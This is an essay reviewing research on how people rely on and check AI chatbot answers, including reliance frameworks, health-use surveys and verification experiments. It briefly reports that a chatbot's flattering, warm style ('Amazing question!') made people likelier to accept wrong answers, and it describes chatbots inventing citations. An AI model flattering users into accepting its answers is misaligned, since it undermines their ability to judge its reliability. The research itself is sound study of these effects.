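All the measures so far, apart from agreement and switching, grade a decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections to it.

First, if we judge decisions by their results, nobody can know whether a decision was appropriate until the result comes in. Yet a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world has chosen well even if the treatment fails. Second, the same decision can receive opposite grades. Suppose an AI makes the same prediction for two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. A bank officer who followed the AI both times would have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the two cases apart.

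Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance. Under this standard, a person relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its answer when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. An unsure person who follows an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time has therefore decided well even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

A user's expectations of an AI should depend on what she knows. If she knows only the AI's record, she will follow either the AI or her own judgment every time. If she also knows details of the case, she can be more selective. An experienced photographer, for instance, usually leaves the camera on automatic exposure but overrides it in snow. The AI's answer can also help her decide. If an AI rarely raises false alarms but often misses problems, a sensible user will accept its warnings but check carefully when it reports no problem.

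Grading by strategy is fairer to a cautious person, because a check can count as sensible even if it finds no error. It is also harder to apply, because a researcher can see whether an answer was wrong but has to work out what the person should have expected. The person's own estimates are not enough, since someone who greatly overrates an AI could follow the strategy faithfully and still make bad decisions.

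Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest judging reliance by whether the user achieved the result she wanted, because many chatbot questions have no single right answer. This extends the idea of appropriate reliance to questions about careers or relationships, but it makes the problem of luck worse, since how a career turns out depends on much more than the chatbot's advice.

### Relying too little and relying on the wrong answers

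In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how good people's strategies are by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it.

Suppose a pharmacist and an AI disagree about whether each of 50 prescriptions is safe, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 27 of the 30 routine prescriptions but only 5 of the 20 unusual ones. The pharmacist can see which prescriptions are unusual, but not which of the AI's answers are wrong.

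Her **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. The **rational baseline** is the best score she could get by always following the AI or always following her own judgment. The AI alone would give her 32 right answers and her own judgment 18, so the baseline is 32. The **rational benchmark** is the best score she could expect by choosing case by case. If she follows the AI on routine prescriptions and her own judgment on unusual ones, she gets 27 + 15 = 42, which is 10 more than the baseline. She would then follow the AI in 30 of the 50 disagreements, so her appropriate reliance level is 60 percent.

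Guo and colleagues then split any shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and is the gap between the benchmark and the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. **Discrimination loss** comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, and is the gap between that best possible score and the person's actual score. They divide both losses by the value of choosing well, which is 10 here.

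| When the pharmacist follows the AI | Right answers | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all 30 routine prescriptions | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| On 20 routine prescriptions | 34 | 34 | 0.8 | 0 |
| On 30 prescriptions at random | 26.4 | 42 | 0 | 1.56 |
| On 20 prescriptions at random | 23.6 | 34 | 0.8 | 1.04 |

A pharmacist who follows the AI on only 20 routine prescriptions is too cautious, but she knows where the AI is strong, so all her loss comes from following it too rarely (reliance loss). Another who follows it on 30 prescriptions chosen at random relies on it exactly as often as she should, so her reliance level would look perfectly calibrated. Yet she does worse than if she had followed the AI every time.

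The example counts every mistake equally, but the framework lets researchers set the payoffs. If approving a dangerous prescription does far more harm than querying a safe one, the ideal pharmacist will query more of the prescriptions that the AI marked safe. Caution then counts as a loss only when it exceeds what the stakes justify.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to earlier experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues gave people logic questions from a law school admission test and advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions,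 so telling them to be more careful in general would not have helped much.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well the ideal decision-maker could have done. Each logic question was different, so Guo and colleagues estimated this benchmark from the experiment's own results. That makes the ideal decision-maker look better informed than any real person could be. They reached the same conclusions with a more modest benchmark that grouped similar cases.

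Their ideal decision-maker can only follow the AI or follow her own first answer. She has no separate option to check, and the time and effort of checking aren't counted, so a pharmacist who spends ten minutes confirming the AI's answer looks the same as one who accepts it at a glance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds that option in a simulation whose users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and compares their choices with those of an "oracle". Such a comparison is necessary because people may have good reason to check less as an AI improves, as the cost rule for a single answer implies.

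### The same 100 answers checked in four ways

A simple example shows what changes when we count the effort of checking. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong, all equally harmful. The person using it catches 80 percent of the errors in the answers she checks, and corrects every error she catches. She never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one.

| Policy | Checks | Wrong answers checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
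|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Check 30 at random | 30 | 3 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Check the 30 most doubtful | 30 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Check everything | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The selective checker and the random checker are equally cautious, since each makes 30 checks. But only the selective checker checks wrong answers more often than right ones, at 80 percent versus 24 percent. The random checker checks 30 percent of each.

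Checking everything leaves the fewest errors, but it takes 70 more checks than the selective policy and prevents only 1.6 more errors, which is 43.75 extra checks for each extra error prevented. It is therefore better than selective checking only if preventing an error is worth more than 43.75 checks. If a check takes two minutes, that is about an hour and a half of the person's time. Preventing a wrong answer about warfarin could easily be worth that much time, but preventing one about a film's running time is not.

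The selective policy is best when preventing an error is worth between about 4.7 and 43.75 checks. Below that range, accepting everything is better. Checking 30 answers at random is never the best policy. If a person can't pick out doubtful answers, each check prevents the same 0.08 errors on average, so they should check everything if preventing an error is worth more than 12.5 checks and nothing if it is worth less.

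When stakes are high, blanket checking can be the right policy even though it involves no discrimination in choosing what to check. But its results can mislead researchers. After her checks, the blanket checker has accepted all 90 right answers and rejected eight of the 10 wrong ones. In the accept-or-reject table, she discriminates better than anyone else in the example because she checked every answer. She may have had no idea beforehand which answers were doubtful.

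To find out whether people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones, researchers have to record which answers they choose to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did this by letting participants open links or search the web before deciding. Participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the AI's output did less outside checking when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This is evidence of selective checking, regardless of what they finally decided.

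The choice of answers in a study also matters. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to put more effort into checking some things than others, and to check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates, because so many are false. A student who follows this advice adjusts her checking to the task, but a study that tested her only on references could mistake her for someone who checks everything.

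Changing the chatbot can show whether someone checks every answer for a reason or out of habit. Suppose one error is as bad as doing 100 checks. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, the checks and the remaining errors together are as bad as 300 checks when the person checks everything, and 390 when she checks selectively. If a better chatbot gets only one of 100 answers wrong, and she is just as good at spotting doubtful ones, the totals fall to 120 and 66, so selective checking becomes the better choice. Someone whose trust is calibrated will check less once she learns of the improvement, while someone who checks out of habit will keep checking everything.

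### Whether people trust an answer that they check

Philosophers disagree about whether checking is compatible with trust. Many hold that we can trust only agents, such as people and organizations, and merely rely on objects. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can also have a kind of trust in a climbing rope, the ground or a search engine. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. This trust lowers the barrier of "monitoring, challenging, checking, and questioning". A person who tests each step across a muddy field relies on the ground but does not yet trust it.

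On this account, the person who accepts all 100 answers trusts the chatbot. The blanket checker does not, because she never stops questioning it, even if she correctly believes that it is right 90 percent of the time.

The selective checker may or may not trust the chatbot in Nguyen's sense. Nguyen says that trust is a general disposition not to question, which can come in degrees and can give way on occasion. If she looks up every answer about drug combinations and accepts the rest without question, she trusts the chatbot on those other subjects. If she inspects all 100 answers for signs of error before choosing 30 to look up, she is more like the person in the muddy field. The random checker leaves 70 answers unquestioned, so she may trust the chatbot in Nguyen's sense, although her trust is placed no better than chance. We can therefore infer little about how well someone discriminates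 between answers from whether she trusts unquestioningly.

People have limited time and attention and must take many things on trust, so Nguyen doesn't recommend questioning everything. In the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen describes unquestioning trust as opening gateways into the mind that are "enormously efficient – and dangerous". Even a careful checker has to stop somewhere, as the woman who reads the warfarin leaflet does when she relies on it without testing it.

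Others hold that intelligent trust seeks evidence, and that checking is one way to get it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that checking a chatbot is a routine practice compatible with trusting it. In a survey of 153 people, mostly students and frequent users, 67 percent agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Trust and checking were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so people who trusted chatbots more did not report checking them noticeably less.

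The survey modestly supports this view, but it measured trust and checking with one question each, and a weak link between them remains possible. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, though still not statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also provides some evidence against this view. People who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, and those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less.

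Even a firm finding of no correlation would not show that anyone's trust was calibrated. The correlation would also be near zero if people checked everything from habit, whatever they thought of the chatbot, or if their checking depended mainly on the stakes.

Random checking leaves 7.6 errors uncorrected, but it gives the checker good evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong. She finds errors in 8 percent of the answers she checks. Allowing for the fifth of errors that her checks miss, she can correctly estimate that the chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time. The selective checker finds errors in 21 percent of the answers she checks, because she has picked out the doubtful ones. If she forgets this, she will think the chatbot is much worse than it is. Checking a few of the other answers at random would correct that impression.

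In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to making calibrated trust the general aim. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the answer about distance, but shelter mattered too.

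Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful in "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes. They argue that researchers misapply it to "large-world" problems, where people may not know what their options are or even what they want. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker needs a settled problem with known payoffs.

The 100 answers are a small-world problem, since each is right or wrong and every error counts the same. The question about warfarin and ibuprofen is close to one, because the woman can settle it by reading a leaflet or asking a pharmacist. But her larger problem is her back. She could check the chatbot's answer perfectly, avoid the ibuprofen and still overlook a treatment she never asked about, or a symptom she should have seen a doctor about. The objection shows a limit to what calibrated trust can achieve,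 but it doesn't provide another way to tell a discriminating checker from a habitual one.

It does suggest a more sympathetic view of habit. Benk and Sokol note that people often settle in advance how they will make a type of decision, by adopting a rule or routine or by delegating it to someone else. "Look up everything a chatbot says about my medicines" is one such rule, and it spares a person from judging each answer. It suits someone who can't tell which answers are doubtful, because if she checked only 30 of them to save effort, she would in effect be choosing at random.

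## Who checks AI answers and what prompts them

Pollsters have surveyed health more than any other high-stakes use of chatbots. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organization KFF, found that 32 percent of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of these users wanted quick advice, but some, particularly younger adults, also turned to chatbots because they had trouble affording or getting care.

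Estimates of how many people use AI for health information vary with the wording of the question. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that one in four of the more than 5,500 adults Gallup surveyed in late 2025 said they used AI for physical or mental health information. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a Pew survey from October in which about two in ten said they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

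Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and asked about reasons for using chatbots. Among those asked, 55 percent used them to get health information quickly, 44 percent to learn about treatments and 42 percent to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor. Pew counted the 1,306 people who gave at least one of eight health reasons as chatbot health users. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all of these users found the information helpful. But people can find a wrong answer helpful, especially if it reassures them.

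It is harder to tell whether these users take what they learn to a professional. About eight in ten adults told KFF that they had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, according to The Star. So chatbots have not replaced doctors for most people, but the figure doesn't show whether anyone asked a doctor about a chatbot's answer. More than half of the AI users in Gallup's survey used it before or after seeing a doctor. Those who used it beforehand may have asked the doctor to check its answer, but others may have used it afterward to check what the doctor had said.

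Some people use a chatbot to decide whether they need a doctor. In Pew's June survey, 29 percent of those asked gave this as a reason. These people can't depend on a doctor to catch a wrong answer, because a falsely reassuring one can persuade them not to see a doctor. The Florida pastor who is suing over ChatGPT's advice alleges that this happened to him.

Cost matters too. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27 percent told Gallup that they wanted to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor, and 14 percent that they could not afford it. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. If checking with a doctor costs these people more, the cost rule implies that they will do it less often, even when they are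 no less worried about errors. NORC also found that use had grown most among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users, who have had little chance to see a chatbot make a mistake.

### What chatbot users report about checking

For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) recruited 300 adults from several countries in May 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept the 297 who passed an attention check. Participants listed the online sources they had used for health information in the past year. For each source, they said whether they had done anything to cross-check the information and whether they had followed the advice.

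Sixty-three people had used a chatbot. Twelve had cross-checked its answers and 30 had followed its advice, so at least 18 followed a chatbot's health advice without reporting a check.

| Source | People who used it | Cross-checked | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
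| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |

Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots than with other sources because fewer followed a chatbot's advice, but fewer also checked it. Trust doesn't explain the lower rate of checking, since participants gave every source a median trustworthiness rating of 4 out of 5.

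The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Someone who checked just one answer all year counts as having cross-checked, so frequent users of a source have more chances to qualify. Suppose two people each check one answer in 20, at random. The one who looks up 50 things on a search engine has a 92 percent chance of checking at least once, while the one who asks a chatbot five questions has a 23 percent chance. If users were like these two, the survey would show far more checking of search engines than of chatbots, even though both groups check answers at the same rate.

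People also used search engines and chatbots for different things. Half of the search engine users had looked up medications, compared with 17 of the 63 chatbot users. Of those 63, 21 had asked about diet and 21 about fitness. Some of the unchecked chatbot advice may have been about exercise routines that would do little harm if wrong.

The people who checked chatbot answers listed 16 methods. Six involved a Google search, six a medical website, three a professional publication such as a paper or book, and one a podcast. Nobody mentioned asking a health professional, though people who checked search engine results mentioned it 40 times out of 132.

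Across all the sources they used, participants with more favorable attitudes toward AI checked slightly less (a correlation of −0.13), and those who felt more able to find and judge health information online checked slightly more (0.12).

The sample had only 63 chatbot users, so the true rate of checking among similar people could plausibly be from about 11 to 30 percent. It also came from a website that attracts people comfortable with technology, and the chatbots of May 2024 made more mistakes than current ones.

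### Why people may overstate how much they check

Surveys about AI in general find much more checking. In Pyae's survey, two-thirds of respondents reported double-checking. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work that falls on people when an AI does not suit their circumstances, and 84.6 percent said they cross-checked AI answers. Google was the most common source (64.5 percent), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1 percent) and Wikipedia (13.9 percent).

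Oyemike and colleagues counted people as checkers if they named any outside source, and as non-checkers if they gave no response or their only response was "I find the answers from AI tools satisfactory". The checkers could therefore include both people who looked up everything and people who were satisfied with most answers but had once looked something up on Google.

People may raise the figure further by remembering the check that exposed an error and forgetting the many answers they accepted without thinking. They may also exaggerate their checking because it sounds responsible, a bias that Oyemike and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample was also unusual, since 95 percent of respondents were under 35 and 79 percent used AI every day. The researchers recruited them through social media and through university and professional networks.

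In the survey, people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say they checked AI answers than people without such complaints (91.5 percent compared with 80.8 percent). Complaints about language or culture, or about difficulty with prompting, made no clear difference. This suggests that doubts about accuracy prompt people to check, rather than annoyance in general. But checking could also lead to the complaints, because people who check more find more errors. Doubts about accuracy also explain only a small part of the reported checking, since four in five people without these complaints said they checked too.

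Users with slow or unreliable internet connections reported somewhat less checking (80.7 percent compared with 87.2 percent). The difference was small enough to be chance, but it fits the rule that people check less when checking takes more time or effort, since each check takes longer when pages load slowly.

### An experiment that recorded checking

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages people opened rather than relying on their memory. They analyzed data from 199 participants recruited through Prolific, whose average age was 46. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

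The researchers chose factual questions on which online sources conflict. One was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognize themselves in a mirror. The researchers' answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study. But a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and many websites credit the elephants.

Participants saw the chatbot's answer as soon as they opened each question. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, and the researchers randomized which ones it got wrong. Participants could write to the chatbot, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened.

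Most people checked either every question or none. Using ordinary websites (not AI tools or AI summaries), 82 people checked all six questions, 63 checked none, and 54 checked some. About 55 percent of participants opened an ordinary website for any one question. If each person had decided separately for each question, with a 55 percent chance of checking, only about five or six people would have checked all six and about two would have checked none.

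People's accounts of their checking did not match this pattern well. After the task, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Thirty-three said they always checked, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, and 51 did not mention checking. So at least 49 of the 82 people who checked every question on ordinary websites did not say they always checked. The researchers had not asked how often people checked, so some may have left it out. Others probably believed they were choosing which answers to check.

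Chatbot companies can also observe their users without relying on the users' memory, but their logs contain only what happens in the chat. In this experiment, the logs would have missed most of the checking. Almost 60 percent of participants never wrote to the chatbot, while 68 percent opened at least one ordinary website. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to write to this one and less likely to open other sources. If we counted messages to the chatbot as checks, we would wrongly conclude that people who trusted chatbots more also checked more.

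### What predicted checking

Many participants said they checked answers that sounded wrong, but they were no more likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The study could have missed a modest difference because only 54 people varied what they did from question to question.

The answers also gave people few clues about which were wrong. The researchers edited the right and wrong versions to have a similar structure, and both included working links. A reader who did not already know about the dolphins had no obvious reason to doubt the answer about elephants. The result shows that people did not detect these errors before checking, but it may not apply to answers that contradict themselves or lack sources.

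People were more likely to check an answer on ordinary websites if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. People who knew more about AI did not clearly check more or less. The researchers measured this knowledge by asking how familiar participants were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "prompt".

| | Opening an ordinary website | Accepting a right answer | Accepting a wrong answer |
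|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Less likely | More likely | More likely |
| Belief that the question was hard for a chatbot | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| More familiarity with AI terms | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Warm style | No clear difference | No clear difference | More likely |

The first two rows look like general caution rather than an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who distrusted chatbots rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones. People also rejected more of both when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, and this belief was associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

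Familiarity with AI terms is the most promising of these traits. When the chatbot was wrong, people who knew more of the terms were more likely to choose the right answer from the four options, and they did not clearly reject more of its right answers. They did not check more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest they were better at judging what they found. But their advantage was not statistically significant when the chatbot's right and wrong answers were combined.

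We can't be sure that low trust or a belief that the question was hard caused anyone to check. After answering each question, participants rated how hard it was for the chatbot, and they rated their trust in chatbots after all six. Someone who searched for the mirror question and found websites that disagreed might have decided only then that it was hard. People who found three errors by checking could have lost trust in the chatbot as a result. Yazan and colleagues treat the trust ratings as a prior attitude, but to show this they would have needed to collect them before the task.

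### Which sources and which style went with accuracy

Opening ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The design of the questions helps explain this, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading ones in the search results, and a web search could easily turn up a page that repeated the error. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, so they had a reason to stop looking if the first website matched the chatbot's answer.

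People who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI-written search summaries, were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with other AI tools can be an alternative to web search, but two details weaken this conclusion. First, opening AI sources was clearly associated with higher accuracy only when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Second, although people who tended to open more AI sources were more accurate overall, a given person was no more accurate on questions for which they opened more AI pages than usual.

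People who tend to consult several AI tools may have been more careful or better at judging answers to begin with. If the tools themselves had improved answers, we would expect people to do better on the questions for which they used them most. The extension recorded which pages people opened, not what they read, so the study can't show how often a second AI corrected the first or repeated its mistake.

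The researchers also tested a warm style of answering. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional language. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

A warm style had no clear effect on whether people checked the AI's answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the warm style when they explained their decisions, and four of them disliked it. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing.

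They also emphasize that the effect on agreement was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. The simplest reading is that a friendly chatbot was more persuasive in general, which would still be harmful whenever the chatbot was wrong. The evidence is fairly weak, since warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right.

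### Were the people who checked everything well calibrated?

Some people checked everything and others checked nothing. Both policies can be reasonable under the conditions of this experiment, so the split may not be just a difference in habit.

The chatbot was wrong half the time and its errors were hard to spot, so people who wanted the right answers had good reason to check all six. Yazan and colleagues describe some of the people who always checked as underrelying on the chatbot. That label fits people who rejected right answers because they distrusted AI, but not those who looked up an answer, found that it was right and accepted it, since they lost only time.

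Participants who cared only about money had good reason not to check any answers. The study paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question, which the paper describes in one place as a payment for answering and in another as a reward for accuracy. If the £0.10 was for accuracy, a check that never missed an error would have gained a participant 0.5 × £0.10, or 5 pence, on average. Participants earned that much in about 14 seconds at the hourly rate. If they received the £0.10 whatever they answered, checking earned them nothing extra.

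So a person with calibrated trust and a person who checks out of habit could produce the same record of checking. Changing the chatbot's error rate could have revealed the difference, but each participant in this experiment faced only one error rate and one reward.

The experiment probably made checking look more common than it is in daily life. A search button sat beside every question, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey abandoned it after learning they would have to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual. To remove careless participants, the researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, but this removed some who had accepted everything. On the other hand, the extension would have missed anyone who searched in a separate browser.

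### Whether higher stakes prompt checking

Some people say they check more when an error could hurt them. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind adults who used Be My AI, a phone app feature that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Participants tried the app in a laboratory, used it for 10 days in their daily lives and then discussed it in interviews. The researchers collected 418 interactions.

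Participants were generally happy to rely on the app for everyday tasks such as identifying food, clothing or cars. They were more careful with medication, and two of them asked a sighted person to identify it rather than risk a mistake. For medication labels, test dates and medical reports, participants preferred to have a sighted person confirm what the app had read or to compare answers from several AI tools.

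In this diary study, the same people described treating an AI differently depending on the stakes, as selective checkers would. But the evidence is mainly what 11 people said about their own choices. They mostly used the app at leisure, in familiar places and when they were not in a hurry, so the diaries contain little evidence of how they act under pressure.

Medication has higher stakes than food, but it is also harder to identify without sight. A person can often confirm by smell or taste that a can contains soup, but two kinds of tablet may feel identical. Labels on bottles are also hard to photograph. One participant could not get a clear picture of a bottle despite trying many angles and distances. That difficulty would have given her reason to ask a sighted person even if the bottle had contained something low-risk, such as shampoo.

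The interactions also suggest that two other things affect whether people check an answer. One is whether it conflicts with what they already know. When the app told a participant that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024, she rejected the date because she knew the salad could not be that old. The other is how hard the answer is to check. A few participants accepted wrong descriptions of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs that they could not easily verify. They may have doubted these answers as much as others but been unable to do much about it.

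Cautious people sometimes make checks that add little. One participant said she would ask the app about colors more than once, especially black, gray and navy, to see whether it gave the same response. Repeating a question can reveal that an AI is guessing, but not that it makes the same mistake every time. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues also noticed that participants sometimes challenged an answer and received a corrected one, but could not tell whether the app had looked at the picture again or was just agreeing with them.

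The experimental evidence on stakes is more limited. *Assistant or Actor?* gave students tasks with different stakes, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of stakes.

The other studies did not vary the stakes experimentally. Yazan and colleagues offered the same small payment for every question. Yun and Bickmore asked only about health, and did not ask whether people checked advice about medication more often than advice about diet. We also can't conclude that people check health answers less by comparing their figure of 19 percent with the 85 percent in Kenya and Nigeria, because the two surveys asked different people different questions, and the health survey counted only checks on chatbot answers about health.

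In a direct test, researchers would ask all participants the same question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. They would tell a randomly chosen half that the answer was for a quiz and the other half that it was for a patient leaflet, then record which sources each group opened before answering. If the leaflet group checked more, the difference could not come from the subject, the difficulty of the question or the kind of person asking. If the AI gave both right and wrong answers in each group, the experiment would also show whether higher stakes made people better at choosing what to check or only made them check more.

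## How people check and how often they catch errors

People can open a source and still miss the error. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened ordinary websites were no more accurate than people who did not. Finding an error depends on where people look and what they can recognize there. The woman who takes warfarin, for example, had at least six ways to check the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen.

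| Check | What she could find | Effort | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with what she knows | A clash with a known fact | Seconds | A fluent wrong answer may not clash with anything she knows |
| Open the chatbot's source | A missing source, or one that doesn't support the answer | Minutes | The source may itself be wrong |
| Search the web | A page that contradicts the answer | Minutes | Many pages may repeat the mistake |
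| Ask a second chatbot | A different answer | A minute | Both chatbots may make the same mistake |
| Work out the answer herself from the leaflet | A warning about the combination | Minutes | She may miss or misread the warning |
| Ask a pharmacist | An error, or a risk she hadn't thought to mention | A call or a trip | The pharmacist may lack a key fact or be wrong |

Much of the evidence on how people use these methods comes from small observational studies. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots for their own research tasks. They did not tell participants beforehand that the study was about checking. Most participants used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the study is better evidence of how people check than of how often current chatbots make mistakes.

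### Own knowledge and plausibility

All 16 researchers compared answers with what they already knew. This takes little effort and works well when an error contradicts a familiar fact. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes an analyst who doubted an AI's list of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*.

The method is weakest on unfamiliar subjects, where people have the most to learn from a chatbot. One researcher in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study admitted to accepting information on such subjects if it sounded plausible. Another took a term she had never heard of as a sign that the answer was useful.

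Chatbots also often began by restating the question, which made the rest of the answer seem relevant. One researcher asked for papers on storytelling and got papers on other topics. The researcher first suspected a badly worded prompt, and noticed the chatbot's mistake only by rereading the whole conversation.

When people can't judge a claim directly, they may rely on its source's reputation. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers explore academic literature with AI. Participants tended to trust papers by authors they knew, and otherwise considered criteria such as the methods, journal and citation count. These are reasonable ways to judge a paper, but they don't show whether the AI has described it correctly.

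### Following the AI's sources

To check a citation fully, a person has to confirm that the source exists, that it supports the claim and that it is reliable. People can stop before confirming all three. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, one participant, a researcher, asked a chatbot for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. The researcher caught one of them by searching for it on the linked page and in Google Scholar and finding it in neither. Another participant found the academic look of the references reassuring in itself.

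Eight of the 15 participants in Gautam and Choi's study repeatedly checked details such as names, years and citations. These checks can expose an invented reference, but confirming a paper's year doesn't show whether the paper is relevant or found what the chatbot claims. One participant complained of citations that were probably genuine but had no connection to the research question.

Checks can also make a right answer look wrong. In research by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, one participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, because the paper used only the term "mind perception". Someone who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot invented the idea. Another participant's chatbot correctly called a paper a study, but the linked website mislabeled it as a systematic review. The participant believed the website and discarded the paper.

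A successful check can make people stop checking. One participant found one quotation in the original paper, then accepted three others without looking for them. Even if one quotation in five were false, one chosen at random would pass four times out of five.

### Searching the web

A web search can find sources that the chatbot did not choose. Researchers in the same study used Google and Google Scholar to confirm that papers and projects existed, and one looked up authors in a directory of computer science publications.

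Confirming that a claim is true is harder, because many websites may repeat the same mistake, as they did with the elephants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Searching had this weakness before people used it to check chatbots. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more true.

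The wording of a search probably affects which pages people find. A search for "ibuprofen safe for a few days with warfarin" is more likely to return pages that support that claim than a search for "ibuprofen warfarin interaction", which doesn't presuppose an answer.

In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, six of the 16 participants postponed checking until they needed to use the information in their research. This can save effort, since there is little reason to check an answer that nobody will use. But people who postpone checking may never do it, and false information they accept at first can continue to influence their reasoning even after a correction.

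### Asking a second AI or the same one again

One researcher in that study used two chatbots side by side throughout the session. Another was reassured when Gemini gave some of the same points as ChatGPT.

If two chatbots disagree on a factual question, at least one is wrong, but the user still has to find out which. Agreement is useful evidence only if the second chatbot is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first gives five wrong answers in 100 and the second repeats four of them. Comparing their answers would expose only one of the five errors.

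Models from different companies can share a weakness. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues posed as a patient who was vomiting and blamed food poisoning, and sent the same messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can lead to a life-threatening complication. All three models first replied with home-care advice and a list of warning signs, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. A patient who compared these replies would have found that they broadly agreed.

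When people check one AI tool against another, both may use the same model. Thinh and colleagues gave people an automatic fact-checker and a chat assistant, both based on GPT-4.1. One participant said they would be "mostly sure" of an answer if the two tools agreed. Another participant got different correlations from the two tools for the same data, so tools that share a model can still disagree.

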